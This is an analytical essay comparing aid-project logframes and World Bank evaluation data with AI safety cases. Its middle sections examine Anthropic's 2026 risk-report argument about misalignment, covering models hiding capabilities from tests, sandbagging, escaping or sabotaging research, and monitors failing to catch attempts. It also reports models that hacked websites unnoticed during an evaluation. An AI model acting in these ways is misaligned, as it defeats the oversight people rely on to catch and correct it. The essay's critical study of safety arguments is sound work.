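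### Ten years of rising ratings

According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the share of projects with monitoring and evaluation rated substantial or high rose from 29% in the 2013 fiscal year to 64% in 2023. The share with outcomes rated at least "moderately satisfactory" rose from 68% to 84%, with almost all of the increase before 2020.

Better monitoring and evaluation may have caused some of this improvement, but the ratings would also rise if teams learned to choose objectives they could meet and indicators they could document. The latest averages are probably also a little too high, because many projects that take longer to report are not yet in the data, and such projects tend to have lower ratings (Independent Evaluation Group, *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023*, 2023).

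The evaluators now do less of the fieldwork that could settle the question. They used to visit a sample of finished projects and write detailed assessments, which covered about a quarter of projects in the period Raimondo studied. The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* shows that coverage fell from 14% in fiscal year 2022 to 3% in 2025, and that the group ended these assessments in 2026. It is replacing them with field studies of small groups of related projects, which may show more about why projects work but won't check the ratings across the whole portfolio.

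Over ten years, the Independent Evaluation Group found major inadequacies in the results frameworks of 83% of the Bank's country programs it reviewed, each of which combines many projects in one country. The share with outcomes rated at least "moderately satisfactory" was 68% at the start of the period and 78% by 2020. If the average was around 70%, at least half of the programs had both a seriously inadequate framework and a rating that high. Either a bad framework does little harm or the ratings are a poor measure of the benefits, and we can't tell which from these figures.

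### Managers, countries and well-monitored failures

*Good countries or good projects?* (Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay, 2013) studied more than 6,000 World Bank projects and found that success varied much more within countries than between them. Raimondo reports that, in that study, differences between project managers accounted for 32% of the variation in outcome ratings, and differences between countries for 19%. Bulman and colleagues later found that a manager's success on other projects strongly predicted success at the Asian Development Bank too.

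These percentages don't mean that a third of success is due to good management. A manager may have only a few projects, so some of what looks like skill will be luck. The Bank also doesn't assign managers at random. Limodio's *Manager Assignment and Project Returns* found that high-performing managers tended to go to low-performing countries, which would make the countries look more alike than they are.

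Good managers may both write clearer plans and run projects better, which could explain any link between plans and outcomes even if the plans themselves contribute nothing. Raimondo's comparison of projects under the same manager is the best available answer to this, since the projects with good monitoring and evaluation (M&E) still did better. But it doesn't rule out that those projects were easier. Vaccinations, for example, are easier than civil service reform both to count and to deliver.

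Many projects with good M&E still have bad outcomes. *Is Good Monitoring and Evaluation the Secret to Success*, a post from the think tank Center for Global Development, analyzed 2,194 World Bank projects that ended between 2009 and 2020. M&E quality predicted the outcome better than the effectiveness of the country's government did, but over 16% of the projects with M&E rated substantial or high ended "below satisfactory". It is unclear from the post whether this includes projects rated "moderately satisfactory". In Raimondo's sample, about 7% of projects with good M&E got one of the three unsatisfactory ratings, or over a third if "moderately satisfactory" is included.

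These failures are more convincing than the successes because the rating rules favor projects with good records. When a well-documented project gets a bad rating, poor records are unlikely to be the reason. Larger projects and those in energy, education and social protection were more likely to fail in this way.

The ratings are fair evidence about a plan's form but poor evidence about whether its theory is true. Projects with clear indicators and usable data tend to get better ratings. The difference is modest once the most circular part is removed, and some of it may reflect a real effect on management. But evaluators can find that a project met its objectives without knowing whether the same thing would have happened anyway, or whether meeting the objectives contributed to the final goal. The sanitation campaign in Odisha could have earned a good rating for building latrines, and only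 comparison with other villages showed that it had not made children healthier.

### Forecasts of economic returns

For some projects, Bank staff estimate the economic rate of return, a prediction that doesn't depend on the choice of objectives. The rate is roughly the annual interest that the project's costs would have to earn to match its benefits to the country. Staff estimate it when the Bank appraises the project and again when construction is finished. The estimate includes an amount and a date for every important cost and benefit, so it is about as exact as a plan can be.

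*Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (Pohl and Mihaljek, 1992) compared the rates of return estimated at appraisal and at completion for 1,015 World Bank projects. The average fell from 22% to 16%, which is still a good return, but many individual forecasts were off by much more. At appraisal, 90% of projects had a forecast between 10% and 40%, and at completion only about half were still in that range. A quarter had fallen below 10%, the Bank's usual minimum for approval, and 8% had a return of zero or less. In the most extreme case, a seed project in India went from a forecast of 158% to a re-estimate of 11%.

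Some of this drop would have happened even if every forecaster had been honest. The Bank rarely approved a project with a forecast return below 10%, so a mediocre project was more likely to get through if staff had overestimated its return than if they had underestimated it. The approved projects would then disappoint on average, even if the forecasts for all proposals were right on average. Pohl and Mihaljek also mention that the agencies proposing projects may have padded their figures with optimistic assumptions.

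It is harder to say which part of the plans was wrong. After adjusting for inflation, the projects cost slightly less than planned, although their costs in dollars were 22% higher than forecast. The shortfall must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere, such as smaller benefits or delays (the average project took six years to build instead of four). Even with hindsight, Pohl and Mihaljek could explain only a small part of the errors using a wide range of variables, including delays, commodity prices and the quality of economic management.

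The true errors may be larger. Staff made the second estimate when the project was about to start normal operations, before most of the benefits had arrived, so it was still largely a forecast. Pohl and Mihaljek suspect that the eventual return may differ from the second estimate as much as the second differed from the first.

A forecast that is only slightly better than chance at separating good projects from bad ones may easily pay for itself when the projects cost tens of millions of dollars. Little and Mirrlees use similar reasoning in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* to argue that the evidence from World Bank projects is consistent with placing a high value on appraisal. They were not neutral, since they had written one of the standard guides to the method. The data can't settle the question, because they include few of the projects that a low forecast would have stopped.

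A cost-benefit analysis can improve the choice of projects only if someone does it before choosing. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (Independent Evaluation Group, 2010) found that staff usually prepared the analysis after the decision to go ahead. It also found that the share of projects justified by cost-benefit analysis had been falling for decades, partly because staff adhered less to the Bank's policy on such analysis and partly because many benefits are hard to value in money.

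Project managers' predictions during the work were not especially good either. The Bank asks managers to report regularly on whether their project is likely to achieve its objective. Raimondo cites a 2014 study by Geli, Kraay and Nobakht, which found that a manager's record on past projects predicted a project's final rating better than these reports did.

### What a study of AI safety cases would need

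To repeat Raimondo's study for AI, a researcher would need a quality score for each safety case, given before the model's release by people who wouldn't also judge the outcome. It would help to score the argument separately from the evidence, which the Bank's M&E rating doesn't do. The researcher would also need to know who developed each model, how capable it was and how many people used it. More capable models may get more careful safety cases and also cause more harm, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that careful safety cases lead to harm.

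The outcomes would have to come from outside the document. They could include incidents, safeguards that attackers broke, and dangerous abilities that outside testers found after release. They would also have to be judged by a common standard. In the invented safety case earlier, the developer claims only that a model gives novices no serious help with *known* biological weapons. As with the twenty pumps, a developer who made the same claim about experts and new weapons would be more likely to be wrong, even if the two models were equally safe.

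Finally, the data would have to include models that developers held back because the safety case was too weak. If good review stops the worst models, a study of released models alone will miss the main benefit of review.

There are far too few safety cases to test whether better ones lead to better outcomes. Given how much the Bank's ratings vary, a study with two equal groups would need about 1,100 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points, which is about the difference Raimondo found using the teams' ratings. Detecting a change in rare harms takes much larger samples. If good safety cases halved the rate of serious incidents from 2% of releases to 1%, a study would need about 4,600 releases for the same chance of detecting it. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, and only a handful of companies write such documents. Several reports from one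 company also provide less evidence than the same number from different companies, because they share authors and methods.

A study like Pohl and Mihaljek's would be more practical, since it needs only a prediction and a later measurement. For example, one subclaim in the invented safety case is that the testers saw the model's best performance. The developer could predict the highest score that anyone will get from the same model on the same test within a year, and outsiders could try to beat it. If ten companies each made ten such predictions, there would be a hundred comparisons after a year, enough to show whether developers usually underestimate their models and by roughly how much.

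## How AI safety cases get from evidence to their main claim

Too few AI safety cases exist to test whether better ones lead to better outcomes, but anyone can check the reasoning in a published one. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, which makes the steps unusually easy to find. The section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

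Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could affect the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. This definition includes silent scheming that ends in a harmless-looking answer, but excludes honest mistakes. The section covers only catastrophic harm and lists eight pathways to it. A model could hold back effort on safety research, sabotage that research, plant something in code or in training data to help future models, escape from the company, run unnoticed inside it, or undermine other AI developers or governments.

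### Eight claims and a sum

In paraphrase, Anthropic claims that:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight that the company relies on.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low.
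5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, the company's safeguards would be likely to prevent or limit it.
6. If the misalignment were unknown and pervasive, they would be only somewhat likely to.
7. The threat modeling is sufficient, so little risk comes from outside the eight pathways.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low.

"Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

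The claims fill in the terms of a sum. The total risk is the "covered" risk (misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways), plus the risk from other pathways, plus the risk from engineered misalignment. The covered risk is itself the sum of the risks from three types of misalignment, and for each type:

> risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

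| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Every risk belongs in exactly one part of the sum, and Claim 7 covers any risk that the eight pathways leave out. This is one advantage over a logframe, which has no row for whatever its other rows omit.

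Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the argument claim by claim. It points out that the argument's sums are accounting identities. They are true by definition, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to work out their terms. Anthropic gives the terms as words, and there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low". If each word covers a tenfold range, such as 1% to 10%, the product of two covers a hundredfold range and the product of three a thousandfold range.

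The last step is therefore a judgment. Anthropic concluded from the claims that the covered risk was very low, but rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. It later linked that uncertainty to incidents in its cybersecurity tests. thezvi agrees with the more cautious rating and notes that Claim 8 would have required it anyway, because the total risk can't be "very low" if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low".

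### Where most of the weight falls

Claim 1 has no cell in the table, but most of the cells depend on it. Much of the evidence in the section is that people looked for catastrophic misbehavior and didn't find it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find it if it was there. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and then tests find nothing. If the tests would have caught the problem nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would have caught it half the time, the chance falls only to 11%, and if the model could reliably hide the problem, the chance stays at 20%. Claim 1 is Anthropic's reason for thinking that its models can't reliably hide such problems. The company accepts that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

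The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests of covert skills, such as reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. But thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize these tests and hide its skill. Treating these results as evidence for Claim 1 therefore partly assumes that Claim 1 is true. The results still have some value, because they would mislead only if a model were already good at concealment and chose to fail. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true of current models, but expects it to be less likely to be true of later ones.

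Claim 3 has four subclaims, which give separate reasons for the same conclusion:

- Earlier Anthropic models suggest that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" (3.1).
- Experiments in which staff trained models to be misaligned on purpose suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely" (3.2).
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training these particular models received would have produced it (3.3).
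- The company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behavior, makes it "unlikely" (3.4).

None of these subclaims is as strong as the "very unlikely" in the claim above them, but together they can justify it if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 3.1 and 3.4 would each, alone, move an undecided reader to odds of 4 to 1 against this kind of misalignment, and that 3.2 and 3.3 would each move the reader to 2 to 1. If the four are independent, their odds multiply to 64 to 1, which is about a 1.5% chance of misalignment. If all four depend on the same fact, together they are no stronger than the strongest one alone, which leaves a 20% chance. The real figure is presumably somewhere between. Subclaims 3.1 and 3.4 both assume that staff would have noticed severe misalignment, which brings the argument back to Claim 1. Anthropic also argues in 3.4 that evaluation awareness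 only partly undermines its assessment. thezvi replies that if the model really were dangerous, which is the case that matters, evaluation awareness would undermine the assessment much more.

Claim 3 is also partly supported by a definition. If pervasive misalignment is the kind that should show up in testing, then unknown pervasive misalignment is close to a contradiction, so it is unsurprising that it is very unlikely. The harder cases all fall under Claim 4. A model that behaves well unless it is confident that nobody is testing it could count as "context-dependent", and thezvi doubts that this is much less dangerous. Yet Anthropic spends about twelve pages on Claim 3 and two on Claim 4, though this exaggerates the gap somewhat because many of the arguments for Claim 4 are weaker versions of those for Claim 3. Still, thezvi found little support for Claim 4 beyond an appeal to the company's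 experience.

Unlike the four reasons for Claim 3, the four subclaims of Claim 5 cover different cases: reversible threats, sandbagging (when a model deliberately does worse than it could), irreversible threats, and use by people outside the company. If one of the reasons for Claim 3 turned out to be worthless, the other three would still support it, but if one subclaim of Claim 5 is false, Claim 5 is false for all the cases that subclaim covered, however good the other three are. Readers can easily miss this difference because a table of contents shows both as a claim with four subclaims.

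The first subclaim of Claim 5 is a short chain. A model trying to do serious harm would probably need many attempts, many of them would happen where the company monitors activity, someone would notice at least one, and the company would then act. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, twenty independent attempts give them an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if they miss the first attempt because they don't recognize what they are looking at, they will probably miss the other nineteen too. thezvi suspects that dangerous behavior might look much like the minor misbehavior that the company already detects and tolerates. In a recent case, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to go back through its records.

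Claims 7 and 8 rest most on judgment. Anthropic gives Claim 7 about two pages and Claim 8 less than one. The argument for Claim 7 is essentially that people thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways. According to thezvi, a company's handling of eight listed risks is good evidence about other risks only if the company hadn't prepared for those eight in particular. thezvi also thinks the section focuses too narrowly on intentional harm, and points to recent failures at OpenAI, where most of the harm was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process.

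METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but have to trust the evidence itself.

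### Bad reasoning in older safety cases

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in safety cases from older industries in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety cases and chose three that non-experts could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately and marked every step that seemed faulty, then agreed on a final list.

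| Safety case | What they reviewed | Fallacies on the final list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying planes over Europe with less vertical distance between them | Nine pages of diagrams | 29 |
| Merging the control of European airspace | Two pages of diagrams | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation | 22 pages of text | 2 |

We can't tell how common such errors are from three documents chosen for being readable, and the two on air traffic were preliminary, but the examples are useful. One claim in the first case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The others were that various aspects of the training had been specified. A later reader could check off all four and still not know whether the training was any good.

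In the second case, one argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands a plane over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this "fallacious composition", which means concluding that a system is safe because its parts are, without checking how the parts interact.

Both readers found the waste repository's case the most convincing of the three, although it made the most ambitious claim, that the clay would be stable enough for at least ten million years. One weakness was that a panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyze, and the document did not mention any that the panel had considered and rejected. Claim 7 in Anthropic's report is open to the same criticism, and the remedy Greenwell and colleagues suggest would suit it too. A developer could list the proposed pathways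 it left out, with the reason for each. Outsiders could then challenge those reasons instead of trying to think of pathways that nobody at the company had considered.

Only eight of the 45 fallacies on the final lists had been marked by both readers. This was partly because one reader stopped marking an error that kept recurring, but even without those repeats they agreed on only about a quarter. They also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. Someone who reviews a safety case alone will probably miss many problems.

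To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies in eight groups: circular reasoning, irrelevant material that distracts from a weak claim, appeals to the wrong authority or comparison, mistakes with probability and samples, unsupported assertions, arguments from a few favorable examples, missing key evidence, and misleading language. They started from five general lists of fallacies and removed the ones they didn't expect to find in a safety case, including emotional appeals, deliberate deception, wishful thinking, and most errors about cause and effect.

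This selection would be odd for aid plans, which consist mostly of claims about cause and effect. It may not suit AI safety cases perfectly either, since arguments about safeguards contain causal predictions. Wishful thinking can also affect an argument without being stated in it, even though no engineer would write "this is safe because we need it to be". The World Bank's economic forecasts, for example, were too high on average without anyone having to state a wish.

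### Which of these faults logframes share

Feakins and colleagues found a simpler fault in recent work on AI. One sketch of a safety case attached the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to evidence, with no argument between them. The missing argument would have had to include the claims that the tests covered the hard parts and that the testers saw the model at its best, as the invented case about biological weapons does. Once these claims are written down, a reviewer can ask whether they are true.

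Aid planners also leave out the reason for a step, but they have a better excuse, since the logframe has no cell for reasons. The planners of the nutrition project in Bangladesh, for example, did not have to explain why advising mothers would change what children ate.

Aid plans and safety cases both often support a claim by restating it. The training example above comes close, because it offers the existence of a training design as evidence that the design is good. USAID's consultants were worried about the same mistake when they required each indicator to be independent of the row below. A planner who writes "twenty villages have working pumps" in the row above "twenty pumps installed and working" has filled in two rows but made only one prediction. The mistake is more dangerous in a safety case, because people may not discover that the claim was unsupported until there is an accident.

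USAID staff used the word "jamming" for squeezing several steps of a results chain into one. Planners could hardly avoid it, because the matrix has only four rows and most projects have more steps. Jamming also hides the assumptions behind the combined steps. In the water project, the seemingly short step from working pumps to clean drinking water requires families to choose the pump over the river, carry the water home and keep it clean.

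Writers of safety cases can avoid jamming because they can add as many levels as they like. Anthropic mostly does avoid it, though its 186-page report has the opposite problem of being hard to keep track of. Claim 4 is a mild example of jamming, since it gives a single "low" for both the chance of context-dependent misalignment and the harm it would do. The subclaims treat the two separately, and one of them argues that current models could not get enough things right to cause a catastrophe. But someone who read only the main claims couldn't tell whether Anthropic thinks this kind of misalignment is rare or mostly harmless. The more serious example is the step from all the claims to the conclusion that covered risk is "therefore very low", which combines several multiplications and an addition.

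The fault in the airspace case has a match in AI, but no close match in a logframe, which usually follows one chain upward instead of adding up the safety of many parts. Feakins and colleagues criticize proposals to write separate safety cases for stages of a model's development, such as pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), because the stages affect each other. Their criticism is reasonable, though splitting a large problem into parts is often the only way to make progress on it. Just as the airspace argument needed an extra claim about handovers between regions, a safety case in stages would need claims about what one stage passes on to the next.

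They also object more generally to a common argument for AI safety cases, which is that industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. That record is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods. Comparisons with aid, including this one, are limited in the same way, so they should specify which faults in aid planning carry over to AI safety cases.

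### Claims that must all hold and safeguards that must all fail

As in a results chain, a set of claims that must all be true is less likely to hold than any one of its claims. If the claims share a cause of failure, though, they are more likely to all be true than if they were independent, because their failures tend to occur together.

With safeguards, both effects are reversed. An attacker or a misaligned model has to get past every one, so adding safeguards makes the whole stronger, and a shared cause of failure makes it much weaker. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of one shared error that defeats all three at once. The chance that they all fail is:

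> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

This is about fifty times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared error, so adding another safeguard with the same weakness achieves almost nothing:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% chance of a shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

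Halving the chance of the shared error, on the other hand, brings the figure for three safeguards down to 2.6%. (The top row shows that the shared error also makes each safeguard worse than 10% by itself. If the 10% already includes the shared error, the figure for three safeguards is 5.0% instead of 5.1%.)

A developer can't learn how often safeguards fail together by testing each one separately. If all we know is that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail together could be anything from 0% to 10%. To narrow that range, the developer has to test them in combination or explain why the same error would not defeat them all.

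In Anthropic's argument, the obvious shared error would be a false Claim 1. If models can hide what they are doing, the alignment assessment is less likely to find misalignment, past experience with Claude is a worse guide, and monitoring is less likely to stop the harm. thezvi's objection to Claim 6 relies on this reasoning. A model with pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has already escaped detection, so the same safeguards are less likely to catch it later. The "share not prevented" in the formula therefore has to be the share for models whose misalignment has already gone undetected, which may be far higher than the average.

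Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Claim 1 is true.

| | Chance of unknown misalignment | Chance that nobody stops it | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim 1 is true | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Claim 1 is false | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The overall chance of misalignment that nobody stops is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 0.9%. This is nearly three times the result of averaging each column first and multiplying the averages, which gives a 1.9% chance of misalignment times a 17% chance that nobody stops it, or about 0.3%. About nine-tenths of the overall risk comes from the one case in ten in which Claim 1 is false. If the real numbers are anything like this, better evidence for Claim 1 would reduce the risk estimate more than better evidence for anything else.

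### Whether to give one number

Anthropic did not put a number on its overall conclusion, and some safety engineers would agree with that choice. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express how much confidence a safety case deserves. They would have reviewers check whether the argument is sound as a logical proof and rests on strong enough evidence. Reviewers would also look at how hard people have searched for defeaters, how they dealt with those they found, which doubts remain, and whether someone has knowingly accepted those doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to carry probabilities up from the evidence to the top claim, but only as one measure among several.

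The main trouble with a single number is that it can hide very different problems. Two safety cases might both come out at 95%, one because a well-understood part fails one time in twenty, and the other because its writers guessed how much a gap in the reasoning mattered. An engineer might reasonably accept the first, but the second needs more work whatever the number. A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement, a fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues call "pseudo-precision".

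People who want a number reply that the decision has to be made anyway. A company that releases a model has judged that the benefits are worth the risk, and it can't weigh those benefits against a risk it knows only as "low". Two readers may agree that a risk is "low" without noticing that one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in 10,000. Numbers can also be checked against results later. Pohl and Mihaljek could show that the World Bank's forecasts were too high only because staff had written down 22% instead of "good".

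In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on their confidence in an AI safety case, an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt helped them improve the safety case. Numbers seem to help reviewers who have to sign off in the same way, because an author who gives an estimate has to say what is being estimated.

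Numbers are most useful where there is something to count, such as how often monitors catch planted examples of misbehavior, and least useful for a claim like Claim 7, which concerns possibilities nobody has thought of. Where one assumption affects everything else, it is better to give separate estimates for if it is true and if it is false than to combine them. In the invented example, this takes one line: "0.1% if Claim 1 is true, 8% if it is false, and a 90% chance that it is true." A reviewer can calculate the single figure of 0.9% from this line and can also see that Claim 1 is the first thing to check.

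## How aid planners handled the assumptions column

In a logframe, a condition as important as Anthropic's Claim 1 would go in the assumptions column, the only place where planners can say how a project might do everything right and still fail. By most accounts, planners used this column poorly.

### What planners wrote there

According to Gasper, planners commonly wrote "proper implementation", repeated the project's own hypothesis, or wrote nothing. Writing nothing is probably the least harmful of these, because a reviewer can see that something is missing. "Proper implementation" is the manager's own job rather than an outside condition, and no result can count against it, because someone can always say that a failed project wasn't properly implemented.

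An assumption isn't useful if it only repeats the plan's hypothesis. In the water project, a planner might write "working pumps will give families clean water" next to the outputs. This restates the step from outputs to purpose without naming any outside condition that could be checked in advance. Gasper found a related fault in a model example that Sida, the Swedish aid agency, issued in 1998. Its objectives included words such as "improved" and "effective", which presuppose that the changes will do some good.

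Gasper gives no count of such entries, but cites a 1983 review of USAID's experience that also found planners too casual about assumptions. Vogel reports that in weak logframes the column had become almost a "too hard" column, and gives the admittedly crude example "Policymakers will read the research." If they don't read it, the planners treat that as outside the program's scope. But getting policymakers to read the research is a large part of the job for a program that does research to change policy.

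One respondent to Bakewell and Garbutt's review for Sida said that the risks and assumptions column is the most important part of the matrix, because the success of most projects depends on how well they cope with the unexpected. It is also usually the part that people take least seriously: "Risks are almost always poorly analysed and just put in for completeness' sake."

That is one person's opinion, and the review was small. Bakewell and Garbutt had planned ten telephone interviews, but they had little time to find the right people, so they also sent out a questionnaire and posted it online. Eighteen organizations replied, including funders, charities in Europe and in developing countries, and consultancies. Bakewell and Garbutt followed up some replies by telephone and interviewed a few other people, all anonymously. They spoke only to headquarters staff, and to only one or two people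 in each organization. The respondents were also self-selected, so people with a grievance about logframes may have been more likely to reply.

None of these reviewers sampled logframes and counted what was in the assumptions column. That would be the obvious way to find out how bad the problem was, and not a very expensive one.

### Why they neglected it

One explanation for the neglect of the assumptions column is that planners were tired when they got to it. Most reached it last, after the indicators and data sources, and Gasper says that by then they were also on the wrong mental track. Gasper quotes a 1994 guide that told users to fill in the assumptions column second even though it is the fourth column, and whoever wrote it apparently didn't notice that this was odd. But Gasper thinks the column's position is more a result of the neglect than a cause of it.

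Another explanation is that the column was designed for more favorable conditions than many aid projects face. Its inventors worked in American engineering and management in the late 1960s, where they could presume that only a few important things might go wrong. Many aid projects operate where the economy is shrinking, staff are hard to replace and support services barely work. An honest list of assumptions for such a project would be very long, but a cell in a one-page matrix has room for only two or three. Gasper suggests that planners who face such a list may fill in the column as a ritual, which still gives everyone a false sense of security.

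Bakewell and Garbutt suggest that a detailed look at the risks might also undermine a plan's whole logic and its chance of funding. If the planners of the Bangladesh nutrition project had written "mothers can act on the advice" and then investigated it, they would have found reasons to doubt their central idea. Someone who does this work well leaves colleagues with a plan that looks worse and more work to do. Some planners prefer to trust what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "Hiding Hand", in which unexpected problems prompt unexpected efforts to solve them. That sometimes happens, but a reviewer can't tell in advance whether it will.

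The column was also used to divide up blame. Morrow and Nkwake (2016) point out in *Assumption-aware tools and agency* that the column's inventors held managers responsible for carrying out the plan, while the superiors who approved the project also accepted its assumptions. This gives a manager a reason to list assumptions but not to make them precise. "Adequate political support" protects a manager much better than "the ministry fills all twelve posts by March", because after a failure someone can nearly always argue that support was inadequate.

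If tiredness was the main cause, moving the column should have helped a lot. The other causes would survive any change of layout.

### The killer-assumption test

A planner who does find a doubtful assumption needs a way to decide what to do about it. The killer-assumption test provides one:

1. **Is the condition essential to the next step, and outside the project's control?** If it isn't essential, leave it out. If the project controls it, make it part of the plan.
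2. **How likely is it to hold?** If it is almost certain, leave it out. If it is likely, write it in the column and monitor it. If it is unlikely, it is a killer assumption.
3. **Can the planners redesign the project?** They might find a route that doesn't need the condition, or add work that brings it about. They then have to start again from question 1, because the new design will have assumptions of its own.
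4. **If they can't, stop.**

The training of birth attendants in Bangladesh shows how this could have worked. The goal of fewer deaths among mothers depended on emergency hospital care, because attendants can't perform surgery, but that care was scarce. The planners could have paid for more of it. If that was impossible, they could have dropped that goal and kept the training for the sake of newborns, whom it did seem to help. So "stop" may apply to one goal and not to the whole project.

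The test is hard to use because planners easily mistake a helpful condition for an essential one. Gasper says that claims that a condition is essential are frequently wrong. The water project may seem to need a shop in the district that sells spare parts, but the village repairers could perhaps order them from the city. Planners who treat every helpful condition as essential will either abandon good projects or, as Gasper warns, add too much to the design, such as a shop, then a delivery service for the shop, and so on.

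"Unlikely" is also vague, and the right cutoff depends on what is at stake. Suppose a project costs $1 million and brings $5 million in benefits if its one doubtful assumption holds, and nothing if it doesn't. It breaks even when the assumption has a 20% chance of holding. At 40%, the assumption will probably fail, so a planner who applied the test strictly would reject the project, even though it is worth $1 million on average (0.4 × $5 million, minus the cost).

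Checking the assumption first would be even better. If a $20,000 survey could reliably show whether the assumption holds, the planners would spend the million only in the 40% of cases where it does. The project would then be worth 0.4 × ($5 million − $1 million) − $20,000, or $1.58 million. The $20,000 survey would save an expected $600,000 by removing a 60% chance of wasting the million. Few assumptions are this easy to check, but many can be checked for much less than the project costs.

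Planners also apply the test to each assumption separately, so a plan with no killer assumption can still be more likely to fail than to succeed, because all of its assumptions have to hold.

### Passing the test by changing the words

In *Assumptions*, a set of training slides for people who write logframes for European Union projects, Isakovic Suni (2022) advises them to "avoid 'killer' assumptions", meaning ones that are too critical. The sensible way to follow this advice is to redesign the project so that it no longer depends on such an assumption. But the advice is about what to write in the column, so a planner can also follow it by writing a different assumption and leaving the project unchanged.

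One of the sample assumptions in the slides is that people who attend a training course have the authority and freedom to apply their new skills at work. Imagine a ministry where only the director can change how anything is done, and the director isn't interested. The assumption is now a killer, and the planners have several ways to get it off the page:

| Response | What the logframe now contains | What changes in the project |
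| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign | A new first activity: the director approves the new procedures before any training starts | If the director refuses, the planners find out before paying for the course |
| Reword | "The ministry remains supportive of staff development" | Nothing |
| Relabel | Nothing, but a separate risk table now has the entry "limited use of skills: medium" | Nothing, unless someone acts on the entry |
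| Lower the objective | "Staff have the skills" in place of "staff use the skills" | Nothing, but the project is more likely to meet its objective |

The reworded assumption is probably true, but a reviewer can catch the change by checking that each row, together with its assumptions, is sufficient for the row above. The row is no longer sufficient, because the director could still refuse to change anything even if the staff attended the course and the ministry remained supportive. A reviewer who only asks whether each assumption is likely to hold will miss this and prefer the reworded version.

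Isakovic Suni also says that assumptions should be specific enough to monitor. "Remains supportive" is too vague for that, so a planner who followed all of the advice would find it harder to justify such an assumption.

Relabeling is more respectable, and the slides come close to recommending it. They describe risks and assumptions as two sides of the same coin, and say that if you aren't sure an assumption will hold, it is probably a risk. This is fine if people read the two lists together. But suppose the column contains five assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, and the risk table contains two more conditions, each 60% likely to hold. If all seven are independent and essential, someone who reads only the column will think the plan has a 77% chance of success, when it actually has a 28% chance.

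### Attempts to repair the column

By 1973, after only two years of using the matrix, USAID had noticed that the assumptions column needed work. Its booklet that year, *Modifications Based on Experience*, offered staff eight optional changes, some of which concerned assumptions.

One change was a new column for verifying each assumption. Staff could use it to record whether the assumption was valid, how much it mattered, whether it had changed, what might make it more likely to hold, and whether it needed more study. The booklet told planners to state assumptions in operational terms, so that they could reduce the uncertainty or even bring the condition inside the project. (The form printed in the booklet still has only four columns, because the new one takes the place of the column for the indicators' data sources. A planner who used it would have had to record those somewhere else.)

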